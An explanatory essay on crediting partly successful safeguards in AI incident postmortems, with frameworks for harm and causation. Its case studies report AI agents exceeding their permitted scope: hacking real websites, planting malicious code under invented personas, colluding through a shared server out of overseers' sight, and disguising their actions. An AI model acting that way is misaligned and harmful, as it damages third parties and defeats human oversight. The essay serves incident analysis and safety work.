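# Crediting Safeguards That Partly Worked in AI Incident Postmortems

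## What it means for a safeguard to have partly worked

When an AI system causes harm, or nearly does, the organisation behind it may write a postmortem, a review of what happened, why, what limited the damage and what will change. Often the damage was much smaller than it could have been, perhaps because an alarm went off in time, a filter stopped most of the bad outputs, or somebody had kept a backup. The reviewer then has to say whether the safeguards succeeded, and neither yes nor no is accurate, because they failed to prevent the incident but kept it small.

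In an invented case, a company lets an AI agent (a model that acts in other software by itself) tidy its customer database. One night an employee tells the agent to delete the test accounts, and it starts deleting real ones. A permission check should have confined it to test accounts, but the check has a bug. After four minutes an alarm for bulk deletions wakes the engineer on call, who cuts off the agent's access. By then the agent has deleted 2,000 of the company's 100,000 customer records. The engineer restores 1,900 of them from the previous evening's backup. The other 100, for people who signed up after the backup ran, are lost for good.

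Here, an incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or came close to causing it. Wei and Heim (2025) adopted a similar working definition in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* after reviewing reporting systems in nine industries. A near miss is an incident that could have caused harm but did not, because of a safeguard or luck. A safeguard is any technical, human or organisational measure meant to prevent, detect, limit or repair harm.

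The words "meant to" in that definition exclude protection that happens by chance. *Safety barriers* (Sklet, 2006), a review of how engineers use the term, restricts it to means "planned to prevent, control, or mitigate" accidents. *Common safety barrier definitions*, from the International Union of Railways (UIC), adds that some person or organisation must be responsible for the barrier. So the company's on-call rota is a safeguard, but an engineer who happens to be awake at three in the morning and looking at the right screen is not.

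The observed harm in the database case is 100 lost records (ignoring the inconvenience to the other 1,900 customers). What the safeguards prevented is harder to state, because it depends on a comparison:

prevented harm = harm expected under the baseline − observed harm

The baseline is the alternative to which the reviewer compares the incident. If the alternative is a company with no safeguards, and the agent would have emptied the database by morning, the prevented harm is 100,000 − 100 = 99,900 records. Expected loss allows for uncertainty, so if there was an even chance that a night worker would have noticed halfway through, the expected loss is 75,000 records and the prevented harm is 74,900. If the alternative is a competent rival whose permission check works, the expected loss is zero and the prevented harm is −100. All three results are correct, but a company that advertises the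 first has picked the most flattering baseline. A reviewer could also have picked the legal minimum or a careful human doing the same job.

The margin, which is easy to confuse with harm, is how much more would have had to go wrong for the worst credible outcome to occur. In this case, that outcome is the permanent loss of every record, and the alarm and the backup would both have had to fail for it to happen. If the company had stored its backup where the agent could delete it too, the same 100 records might have been lost that night, but with a much smaller margin.

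### Layers that fail separately

The company in the example had several safeguards, which acted at different moments. Prevention, which is meant to stop a harmful action from starting, failed. Detection took four minutes. Response, which contains the event once somebody knows about it, worked immediately. Recovery repaired 95% of the deletions. Terms vary between fields, and "recovery" is especially easy to misread. In the railway definitions it means regaining control before an accident, while software engineers use it to mean repair afterwards.

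AI developers layer safeguards in this way on purpose. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in an update on technical safeguards, describes every current technique as flawed but argues that layering them can still give much stronger protection, since one may hold where another fails. A typical stack combines a model trained to refuse harmful requests with input and output filters and separate monitors. Attackers still get past safeguards at a high rate, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Developers who layer safeguards therefore expect some to fail sometimes, and a failed layer alone is weak evidence that the whole design was bad.

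Each layer also does a different job. *AIR* (2026) presents an incident-response system for AI agents that detects an incident, contains it, recovers from it and then "eradicates" it by writing a new rule to prevent a repeat. When the researchers removed the structured repair step and left the agent to clean up after itself, repairs succeeded much less often. When they removed the rule-writing step, the same incidents recurred more often, so good repairs did not make up for the missing rule.

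The same person can cause a failure and limit its damage within minutes. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter from the company's handbook on running large services, describes an engineer whose software release took down a critical service despite thorough testing. The engineer reversed the release immediately, and the outage lasted four minutes. Google credits the quick reversal with averting a much longer outage. Colleagues gave the engineer two bonuses, and thousands of people applauded at a company meeting in 2014.

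A single layer can also have mixed results. Google's *Example Postmortem*, a template built on a fictional 66-minute outage of a Shakespeare search engine, lists fast monitoring under "What went well". The engineers' response ends the outage, but clumsily. In the timeline, they send traffic back to servers that promptly fail again, and they discover that their estimate of the extra capacity they need is wrong by a factor of ten.

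An engineer's blog post, *what went well is more than just a pat on the back* (2025), argues that recording what responders did well shortens future incidents more than recording what broke, because the next incident will have a different cause but the response skills will carry over. This is a practitioner's claim, not a measurement, but it gives a practical reason to record successes, apart from kindness to the people involved.

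### Why the harm stayed small

Limited harm does not show that a safeguard limited it. Suppose a hospital's AI assistant drafts a prescription for ten times the right dose, and the patient comes to no harm. This could happen in three ways.

- The hospital's own dose-checking software rejects the order. The organisation's safeguard worked.
- The order goes out, and a pharmacist at an independent shop across town finds it odd and rings the ward. Someone else's precaution worked.
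- Nobody notices anything, but the patient went home an hour earlier and the order arrives at an empty bed. That was luck.

The outcome is the same each time, but what the hospital can expect next time differs. The hospital can test and maintain its own software, but it has no control over the pharmacist, who may be busy or may have retired, and no reason to expect another empty bed.

Standard definitions of a near miss don't distinguish between these explanations. The Institute of Medicine's *Patient Safety* (2004) includes errors that did no harm because of "chance, prevention, or mitigation". The definition from the VA National Center for Patient Safety, which serves the US veterans' hospitals, uses the phrase "either by chance or through timely intervention". Such broad definitions suit a reporting system, which is meant to collect all of these cases, but they don't help determine whether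 a safeguard deserves credit.

Real cases can also mix the explanations. *Adverse Events, Near Misses, and Errors* (2019), a primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), describes a nurse who offers a patient the pills meant for their roommate. The patient sees that the pills are wrong, refuses them and tells the nurse. The hospital benefits from someone else's precaution, but also from luck, because the patient happens to be alert. AHRQ notes that a confused patient might have swallowed the pills. In a similar AI incident, described in the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026), an outside software maintainer refused malicious code from an agent the institute was testing.

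Cases where staff catch an error without any procedure telling them to are harder to classify. The Institute of Medicine uses a model in which an initial failure creates a dangerous situation, the official barriers fail to deal with it, and then an informal and mostly human "recovery" prevents harm. An unplanned catch like this is not a safeguard under Sklet's definition, but the Institute of Medicine treats such catches as a strength of the system and often what separates harm from no harm. Both positions seem right but incomplete. The hospital hired and trained the nurse who noticed the error, so calling the catch "luck" gives the hospital too little credit. But a reviewer who credits a double-check procedure that does not exist makes the hospital look safer than it is.

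Google's template has a separate heading, "Where we got lucky", which at least makes the writer try to distinguish luck from safeguards that worked. Two entries under it are that a mailing list of Shakespeare enthusiasts had a copy of the newly discovered sonnet the search engine was missing, and that the server logs pointed to the bug. Whether the second was luck is debatable, since somebody presumably decided to keep those logs.

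Health.mil's *Patient Safety Event (PS Event)* (2023), a glossary entry from the US military health system, uses "near miss" only for events that never reached the patient and "no-harm event" for those that reached the patient but did no damage. If a patient swallows an overdose and feels fine, none of the barriers against giving it deserves credit. The distinction is less useful for showing that a barrier worked, because the order sent to the empty bed never reached a patient either.

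### Placing the event

Wei and Heim describe how far an event went by dividing the path to harm into four stages, illustrated here with the database case.

| Stage | Meaning | In the database case |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Conditions or capabilities in a system that enable it to cause harm | The agent can delete records, and its permission check has a bug |
| Situation | A hazard exposed to an environment where it could cause harm | The company connects the agent to the live database |
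| Near miss | An event that could have caused harm but did not, generally because of circumstances beyond the system's control | The agent tries to delete real accounts while the database happens to be offline |
| Harm event | An event in which the system did cause harm | The agent deletes the records, and 100 customers lose theirs for good |

Wei and Heim call hazards and situations "issues" because they are conditions, and reserve "incident" for near misses and harm events because those are things that happen. Testers can discover an issue before anything goes wrong, but an incident can be observed only once the system is in use in the real world. Their example of a near miss is a political deepfake that an AI system generates but social media platforms remove before it spreads, so the precaution that worked was the platforms' rather than the developer's.

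The OECD, an intergovernmental body that tracks AI incidents, also uses the term "hazard". But its definition, quoted in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), covers any event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident, so what Wei and Heim call a near miss can be a hazard in the OECD's sense.

Most incidents probably stop at the near-miss stage. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm, 18% did minor or temporary harm and under 1% did major harm. But near misses are not a fair sample of accidents. The Institute of Medicine describes research on medication errors in which modest overdoses were more likely to end in harm than massive ones, because staff were more likely to give them. People may likewise catch the most alarming drafts most reliably.

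The stages don't distinguish partly contained incidents by the amount of harm, since losing 100 records and losing 100,000 are both harm events. The boundary between a near miss and a harm event is also unclear. If the backup had restored all 2,000 records within the hour, some reviewers would call the incident a near miss, and others would count an hour without an account as harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists this boundary among the field's unsettled questions and finds that legal definitions mostly cover narrower categories of event.

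### Three questions inside one verdict

A reviewer who answers "Did the safeguards work?" with a pass or a fail is answering at least three questions at once. These are how much harm occurred, what the safeguards prevented, and whether they were adequate given what people knew beforehand.

In a variation of the database case, a routine test had exposed the bug in the permission check a month earlier, and a manager had put off the repair to meet a deadline. The harm was still small, because the safeguards prevented almost all of what would have happened without them. But they were inadequate, because the company knew that the one meant to stop the deletions from starting did not work. A postmortem that records only a "pass" leaves out the manager's decision, while one that records only a "fail" leaves out the alarm and the backup, which the company ought to keep.

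Medicine has long treated these questions separately. AHRQ's primer reproduces two cases from a large study of patient records. In one, a patient had a stroke during an examination of the heart's arteries. The examination was justified, the doctors performed it in the standard way, and the patient was not at high risk. In the other, a doctor reassured a man with rectal bleeding after a limited examination, and 22 months later the man turned out to have colon cancer that had spread. Both patients suffered serious harm from their care or the lack of it, but the reviewers found substandard care only in the second case. AHRQ also describes "ameliorable" events, which nobody could have prevented but which better follow-up would have made less severe. For instance, a doctor reasonably prescribes a diuretic to a patient with heart failure, but the patient goes home without a blood test booked for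 the following week.

The adequacy question is the most exposed to outcome bias, which is judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what was known at the time. Luck can make a reckless choice look sensible or a careful one look reckless. Reviewers can counter this by asking what standard applied when the decision was made. Under the VA's rules for reviewers, which include one version of this test, a failure to act counts as a cause only if someone already had a duty to act.

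Standards for what counts as preventable change, however. AHRQ suggests that after researchers published a set of measures against bloodstream infections from catheters, reviewers may have begun to regard all such infections as preventable, including ones they would earlier have attributed to bad luck. Even highly trained reviewers reading the same patient's chart agree only moderately on whether care caused harm, and they can also disagree about whether the harm was preventable. Reviewers of AI incidents work from newer standards that change faster.

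## Working out which safeguards held in an incident

A reviewer needs to know which safeguards had any effect before estimating how much harm they prevented. "Our defences limited the impact" could refer to a filter that blocked an attack, a filter that nobody had switched on, or an outsider who noticed the problem by chance. To tell these apart, the reviewer needs a timeline and a list of safeguards, and has to ask the same few questions about each safeguard.

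### Building the record

The timeline starts with the decisions about how to set up the system and runs until the harm stops spreading. It should show separately how long the alarm took to go off and how long containment took after that. The company in the database case could have advertised an instant response even if the alarm had taken four days instead of four minutes.

Next, the reviewer lists every safeguard that the organisation had, believed it had or had decided to do without, along with any precautions that outsiders took. Six questions apply to each:

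- Was it on?
- Did the event test it?
- Did it work?
- When did it act?
- Who owned it, meaning who had to maintain it and who could turn it off?
- What evidence supports the other answers?

Investigators can easily forget to ask whether the event tested the safeguard. Suppose the company in the database case also had a filter to stop the agent from emailing customer data to outsiders, but the agent sent no emails that night. The filter was on and did not fail, but it prevented nothing, so it earns no causal credit. Causal credit is a finding that a named safeguard reduced the harm, and by how much. The Decoder reports that METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, likewise wants investigators of agent misbehaviour to establish which safeguards were active. METR also wants them to ask whether the agent would have gone further in other circumstances, which is relevant to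 the margin.

A design document is poor evidence that a safeguard was on. In July 2026 Irregular, a security firm that tests models for OpenAI, ran hacking exercises that were meant to be offline, and told the models they had no internet access. According to OpenAI (2026), a misconfiguration had left the test environment connected. The fictional target of one exercise happened to share its name with a real domain, and a model broke into the real website, found credentials there and used them. Trying to load a web page from inside the environment would have shown that the network isolation was off, even though the test plan listed it as on.

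### Finding the holes

The usual picture of layered safeguards is the Swiss cheese model, which the British psychologist James Reason developed in the 1990s to explain accidents in complex organisations. Each layer is a slice of cheese whose holes open, close and move as conditions change, and an accident happens when the holes in all the slices briefly line up. Reason traced the holes to two sources. Active failures are mistakes and rule-breaking by the people operating the system, and they take effect at once. Latent conditions are weaknesses that designers and managers introduced earlier, sometimes by years, and that do no damage until something else goes wrong.

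Evidence of active failures and latent conditions is found in different places. In the version of the database case where a manager postponed repairing the permission check, the night's activity logs would show the agent deleting real accounts, but the manager's decision would be in a bug tracker or an email from the month before. A reviewer using Reason's model therefore needs alarms and activity logs from the event, plus older records of configuration changes, test results, staffing and postponed repairs.

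*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts such methods to AI agents. It sorts causes into three groups, each of which requires different records.

- **System factors** come from development. They include training data, the developer's standing instructions and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects a model to its tools. The reviewer needs system documentation, change logs and the scaffolding's own logs.
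- **Contextual factors** belong to the particular case, such as an ambiguous task or a web page with malicious instructions hidden in it. The reviewer needs the user's prompts, the outside content that the agent read, and records of each tool's version, permissions and errors.
- **Cognitive errors** are observable flaws in how the agent took in information, interpreted it, chose a course of action or carried it out. The term does not imply a human-like mind. The reviewer needs the agent's actions, with timestamps, and its reasoning traces, the text in which a model works through a problem.

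Reasoning traces do not always match the process that produced the action, as Ezell and colleagues acknowledge. A trace can therefore suggest an explanation but not confirm it.

The framework is meant to explain failures, but it can also be used to explain successes. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep the inputs and outputs of every component, including filters, and a filter's log can show what it blocked as well as what it let through. Anthropic's default in 2025 was to keep inputs and outputs for 30 days, so a slow review could have started after the evidence was deleted. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers set a default retention period and extend it when an incident needs investigating.

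Outsiders often cannot determine which safeguards held in an incident. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant, let an attacker extract confidential data by sending a malicious email. Public information shows that Copilot's defences caught neither the malicious input nor the harmful output, but it does not explain why. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it, but nobody outside the company can judge how well the fix works without the logs and design documents.

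### The AI Security Institute's test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked AI agents to break into simulated networks and retrieve hidden data. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI found that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

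The most serious run lasted 34.5 hours, according to Gooding's *UK Cyber Test*, a software-security firm's web article about AISI's technical report. The agent mistook a real open-source project for a way into the exercise. It proposed a change to the project that hid malicious code, then invented people to vouch for the change. Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, spotted the code and warned the project's maintainer, who rejected the change. Demir later described the episode to Reuters, in a story carried by Carrier Management (2026).

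The unsanctioned activity ran from 25 to 28 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes. Within an hour of the alert, and about three days after the activity began, they had stopped every run and isolated the machines. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that AISI also suspended access to four models across the organisation.

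Applied to this incident, the six questions give the following record.

| Safeguard (owner) | On? | Tested? | Did it work, and when? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters against hacking (the developers, but AISI could turn them off) | No, by choice | No | Off throughout | Test settings, from AISI |
| Limits on internet access (AISI) | No, by choice | No | Off throughout | Test settings, from AISI |
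| Training to behave acceptably (the developers) | Yes | Yes | Failed in 10 runs, 25–28 July | AISI's review of all 122 runs |
| Instructions about what was in scope (AISI) | Partly | Yes | Failed in the same runs | The prompt, as OpenAI describes it |
| Sandbox separating the agents from AISI's other systems (AISI) | Yes | No | Unknown, as no agent tried to break out | AISI's review of the runs |
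| Live monitoring able to block actions (AISI) | Did not exist | No | Absent throughout | AISI's own admission |
| General security monitoring (AISI) | Yes | Yes | Yes, but only on 28 July | The Tor alert |
| Emergency shutdown (AISI) | Yes | Yes | Yes, within an hour of the alert | AISI's account |
| A bystander's check of the code (Demir) | Not planned | Yes | Yes, before the maintainer decided | Archived messages and emails that Reuters checked |
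| Review of proposed changes (the project's maintainer) | Yes | Yes | Yes, after Demir's warning | The same messages |
| Suspension of abusive accounts (GitHub, the site that hosts the project) | Yes | Yes | Partly, after agents had used the account | Gooding |
| Isolation of automated checks on code (GitHub) | Yes | Yes | Yes, malicious code ran in at least 53 containers but apparently did not escape | Gooding |

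Until the alert, very little restricted the agents. AISI had deliberately turned off the filters and opened the internet to measure what the models could do at full strength. Safeguards left off like this still need a row, because somebody chose to do without them. AISI says that such settings were common practice and that it had judged the risk of open access acceptable for earlier models, but it admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. Willison (2026), a software developer who read the technical report, was most surprised that the agents had no network restrictions. With neither those nor filters in place, he found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising". Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, points out that in this case and two similar ones nobody was fully monitoring the agents in real time.

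Whether the instructions count as "on" is debatable. According to OpenAI, the prompt identified the networks that the agents were to attack and named several systems as out of scope, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. AISI considered everything outside the simulated networks off limits. The security writer Bruce Schneier concluded from the same prompt, in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), that the models had found loopholes in the rules without breaking any. In the two most serious Mythos 5 runs, the prompt also contained an error that ruled out the intended way in, so the agents could not complete the task as instructed. The error does not fully explain the misbehavior, since agents in other runs misbehaved with correct instructions. "Partly" seems the fairest entry, and AISI is responsible for the gap because it wrote the prompt.

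AISI mentions the sandbox when it discusses what limited the damage. But the agents never tried to break out, so the incident provides no evidence about whether the sandbox would have held. The same is true of the email filter in the database case.

AISI acknowledges that the malicious code failed because other people were cautious. It describes the margin in several cases as narrow, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". Demir had no role in the project and was looking for open-source work to improve his CV after more than 20 internship rejections. When he posted his warning, two accounts, both run by the agent, replied explaining in detail why he was wrong, and he told Reuters that he began to doubt himself. He asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to check his suspicions, and stood by his warning. He had also taken care to run the code in an isolated container. The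 agent briefly gained control inside the container but got no further, though it might have done so on an unprotected laptop.

The maintainer's review was a planned safeguard, but it belonged to the project, not AISI. It was also not independent of Demir, because the maintainer read his warning before deciding and might otherwise have accepted the change. Nobody had planned Demir's check as a safeguard. It reflected his judgement as well as luck, since AISI had no reason to expect a sceptical student to turn up. Gooding reports that in a separate Anthropic evaluation, Mythos 5 published a malicious package directly to a public software library, with no human review. The package ran on 15 real systems before the library removed it. The two attacks differed in other ways, so the comparison is only weak evidence of how much human review helped.

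A reader who summarised the technical report in a comment under Schneier's post wrote that some agents failed partly because they ran out of tokens, the units of text that a model processes. If AISI set the token limit to control costs, it was not a safeguard, even if it helped. AISI could make it one by choosing a limit with safety in mind.

The general monitoring and the shutdown are therefore the only AISI safeguards that deserve causal credit, and only for preventing whatever the agents would have done after 28 July. AISI plans to add network controls, monitoring that can block actions as they happen, and checks that tasks are solvable as intended. These all correspond to rows marked "no", "partly" or "did not exist".

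### Alarms that did not stop an attack

In OpenAI's own incident that July, alarms went off well before the worst harm but achieved less. The company was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could reach a shared server that supplied software packages. They used this server as a message board and a route to the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

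About 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with one another used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI says the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the attack, but those guardrails were off during these tests.

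People at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble on three occasions:

- **Around 26 May**, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and instances of forbidden internet access.
- **On 27 June**, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package server to communicate and to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
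- **On 5 July**, after the agents' traffic had knocked the server out, another alarm led responders to discover that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, revoked credentials, blocked the flaw and rebuilt the server. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents were back on the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as having missed the warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI puts it more mildly, writing that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It also discloses that an internal team had seen the message board in May and responders had found it in June, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response were unaware of the board and its significance. The detection had worked, but nobody with the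 authority to stop the tests had connected the findings.

The package server was also a weakness shared by several safeguards. OpenAI relied on it to let agents install software without connecting to the internet, and many workloads shared the same login to it. When agents took it over, they defeated both the network isolation and the separation between agents. A reviewer who counted these as two independent layers would have overestimated the margin of safety. OpenAI has since concluded that its controls must overlap and be independent.

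Another alarm went off at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, while agents were attacking OpenAI's own research systems. The attack on Hugging Face had ended six days earlier. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. Over those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, a category that includes passwords and access keys, and took control of an underlying machine. AISI had gone from alert to shutdown in less than an hour.

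The outside investigation can confirm only part of this account. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and examined more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July, and their scope excluded the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's response. They also did not see the company's report before it came out. The account of the missed warnings therefore comes mostly from OpenAI itself. It is more believable because it embarrasses the company, but OpenAI may have left out something worse.

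The investigators also found that agents had disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI, by contrast, reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements seem hard to reconcile, though they may concern different records. Where an agent might have altered a log, a reviewer should look for a copy the agent could not reach, such as network records or the victim's own logs. The same applies to the AISI case, where the agent edited its earlier posts after Demir challenged it, and Reuters relied on archived copies.

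It is not entirely clear what ended the attack. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, according to Dubach's summary of the company's timeline. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face announced, five days before OpenAI admitted responsibility, that it had caught and contained an intrusion. Hugging Face's safeguard deserves credit, but METR found that many of the agents' runs had already ended early on 12 July, for reasons it could not determine, so some of the containment may have been an accident of scheduling.

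### What detection is worth without a response

The alarm on 27 June gets no causal credit for that day, because the evaluation continued after the alarm went off, just as it would have without it.

The alarm of 5 July deserves a little credit. It led OpenAI to close one route and to report the flaw to the server software's developer, which may have protected other users. Agents tried three times to reach the internet the next day and failed. About 35 hours later they succeeded through a flaw that OpenAI did not know about. But the pause in cyber evaluations, which lasted until 7 July, may explain part of that delay.

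If a reviewer stopped there, however, a company that ignored its alarms would look worse than a company with no alarms, which could discourage companies from installing them. It is better to record detection and response on separate rows. On 27 June the monitoring tool worked, and OpenAI should keep it, but the decision to let the run continue failed, and that row has a different owner. Detection and response earn causal credit together, and only when an alarm leads someone to reduce the harm.

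An ignored alarm does count against the organisation when reviewers judge adequacy, because it shows what people knew. Reviewers risk outcome bias here, since the on-call staff could not foresee the attack on Hugging Face. But the staff knew that agents were using the package server for unapproved purposes, which was a reason to pause regardless of what happened later. It is less clear whether they already had a duty to pause, which is the VA's test. The advice that stopping was "not required" suggests that the staff saw no such duty.

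OpenAI's new monitoring system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If the teams it pages cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to end an evaluation automatically when nobody answers the page.

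## Estimating the harm a safeguard prevented

Once a reviewer knows which safeguards acted, they need to work out how much harm those safeguards prevented. Prevented harm is the harm expected under the baseline minus the observed harm. The observed harm is usually in the records, but the harm under the baseline never happened, so someone has to estimate it.

The estimate depends on which safeguards the reviewer imagines removing. In the database case, the agent deleted 2,000 of 100,000 customer records before the alarm led to its shutdown, and the backup restored all but 100. Suppose that 300 customers in total had signed up since the backup ran, and that without the alarm the agent would have emptied the database by morning. With only the backup, the company would have permanently lost 300 records instead of 100, so the alarm prevented the loss of 200. With only the alarm, it would have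 lost 2,000, so the backup prevented the loss of 1,900. With neither, it would have lost all 100,000, so together they prevented the loss of 99,900.

The alarm looks almost worthless by itself because the backup would have restored the lost records without it. A reviewer who counted hours of disruption instead of lost records would probably rate it much higher. Reviewers should therefore state which safeguard the baseline removes, which safeguards it leaves in place and how it measures harm. They should also base it on what they have learned about that night. An average night, when the agent deletes nothing it shouldn't and the alarm prevents nothing, is a poor guide to a night when the agent was already deleting real accounts.

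### Two definitions of harm

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, measure harm against a default action. They compare how well off a person is after what an agent did with how well off the same person would have been if the agent had taken the default action. A shortfall is harm and a surplus is benefit:

harm = average of max(0, value of default outcome − value of actual outcome)

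benefit = average of max(0, value of actual outcome − value of default outcome)

The average covers everything that might have happened under the default, weighted by how likely each possibility is given what did happen. For a safeguard, the action is running it and the default is leaving it off. "Benefit" is the harm the safeguard prevented, and "harm" is any damage the safeguard itself did.

A net figure can hide harm that the safeguard itself caused. Richens and colleagues describe a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, so 80% survive. A second cures 80% and kills 20%, so again 80% survive. But of every 100 patients given the second treatment, 10 die who would have recovered untreated, while the first causes no such deaths. An automatic shutdown that stops attacks but occasionally cuts off a hospital's records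 system resembles the second treatment, and a postmortem that gives only its net effect omits the harm to the hospital.

The default action need not be doing nothing. Richens and colleagues suggest a placebo when assessing a drug's effect, and standard clinical practice when assessing negligence. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object that a definition based on a default action can miss real harm. Suppose a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a rare allergic reaction, far worse than the original illness. If following the guidelines is the default, the treatment doesn't count as harmful, because the doctor took the default action. Beckers and colleagues instead use a default level of wellbeing. An event harms somebody if it causes an outcome below that level and an alternative could have led to a better one.

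The choice of default matters when a company defends itself by pointing out that its safeguards matched industry practice. If harm is measured against industry practice, the company cannot have harmed anyone. Under a default in which customers keep their data, the company harmed those who lost it, and industry practice is relevant only to whether the safeguards were adequate. This second default seems better for a postmortem, since the customers' records are gone whether or not the company followed industry practice.

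The two papers also treat causes differently. The basic definition in *Counterfactual harm* uses a "but-for" test, under which an action counts as a cause only if the outcome would have been different without it. This test fails when another cause would have produced the same outcome. Beckers and colleagues borrow an example in which Batman drops dead of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. He would have died anyway, so by the but-for test the heart attack did him no harm.

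Layered safeguards create the same puzzle in reverse. Suppose an input filter blocks an attack that an output filter would also have blocked. The but-for test gives the input filter no credit, because there would have been no harm without it either. Beckers and colleagues allow the reviewer to hold some facts fixed as they actually were. Here, the output filter blocked nothing, because the attack never reached it. If the reviewer holds that fact fixed and removes the input filter, the attack succeeds, so the input filter was the cause of the block. Their paper is about harm, but the reasoning also applies to prevention.

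Richens and colleagues can reach the same answer with a more general version of their definition, which counts only some of the causal paths from action to outcome. Beckers and colleagues object that whoever builds the model chooses the paths and so can tailor the result.

Their own definition also leaves choices open. In one example, a self-driving car comes upon a stationary car and swerves into a safety fence, injuring its passenger, Bob. If its only options were the fence or a worse crash, the car harmed Bob, but the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and that he would have steered clear. If the reviewer adds that option and Bob is right about his driving, the justification fails. Beckers and colleagues don't try to settle the dispute, but they use their definition to show that it is about which options to consider.

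In a postmortem, the but-for comparison is the right way to estimate how much worse things would have been, while the test that holds facts fixed is better for identifying which safeguard prevented the harm. A reviewer can consistently report that the input filter stopped this attack and that the company would have suffered no extra harm without it. Beckers and colleagues extend their approach to amounts of harm in *Quantifying Harm* (2022).

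### The chance that the safeguard made the difference

A reviewer often can't be sure whether harm would have occurred without the safeguard. Randomised tests can supply part of the answer. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) uses a measure called the probability of necessity, which Pearl introduced in 1999. It is the probability that an outcome would not have happened without a suspected cause, given that both did happen. The paper's applications are mostly diseases and lawsuits, but the measure also suits safeguards. In that case, the cause is that the safeguard was on, and the outcome is that no severe harm occurred.

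Suppose a developer runs an agent many times and decides at random whether to turn a safeguard on. Severe harm occurs in 20% of runs without the safeguard and 5% of runs with it. Later, a run with the safeguard on ends without severe harm. How likely is it that the safeguard prevented severe harm in that run?

Out of 1,000 protected runs, 950 end well and 50 end badly. Without the safeguard, about 200 of the same 1,000 would have ended badly. If the safeguard never causes harm, the 50 bad runs would have gone badly anyway, so it rescued 200 − 50 = 150 runs. At the other extreme, the safeguard itself caused all 50 bad endings, in runs that would otherwise have been fine. In that case, all 200 runs that were heading for severe harm are among the 950 that ended well, and the safeguard rescued every one. Dividing by 950 runs gives

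0.15 / 0.95 ≤ probability of necessity ≤ 0.20 / 0.95

or about 16% to 21%. Tian and Pearl prove that nobody can narrow this range from the same data without a further assumption. If the developer can rule out the safeguard ever causing severe harm, the lower figure is exact. The calculation treats the 20% and 5% as known. With only 100 test runs on each side, sampling error would add a good deal more uncertainty.

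The developer could also truthfully advertise that the safeguard cuts severe harm by 75%, because it prevents harm in that share of the runs that would otherwise have ended badly. The 16% is lower because it is a share of all the runs that ended well, most of which were never in danger. Even a perfect safeguard would reach only 20% on that measure.

Tian and Pearl note that courts have often held a defendant responsible when exposure more than doubled the risk, which puts the probability of necessity above one half. A safeguard cannot meet that test if 80% of unprotected runs end well, because more than 160% of protected runs would have to end well. The reviewer then needs evidence from the run itself. If a log shows that the safeguard blocked a working attack, the relevant comparison is with unprotected runs that also faced a working attack, and the probability of necessity may be close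 to 100%.

Records from ordinary use can mislead, because people tend to turn safeguards on when they expect trouble. Suppose a company makes 1,000 runs and protects the riskier 500. Of the protected runs, 40 end badly, compared with 20 of the unprotected ones. The protected runs fail twice as often because they were riskier to begin with, but the records alone make the safeguard look harmful. The randomised tests show that about 200 of the 1,000 runs would have ended badly without the safeguard. Only 20 of those were in the unprotected half, so the other 180 were in the protected half, where only 40 runs ended badly. The safeguard therefore rescued between 140 and 180 of the 460 protected runs that ended well, or 30% to 39%. This calculation uses Tian and Pearl's formula for combining ordinary records with randomised tests, which works only if the tests cover the same mix of runs as ordinary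 use.

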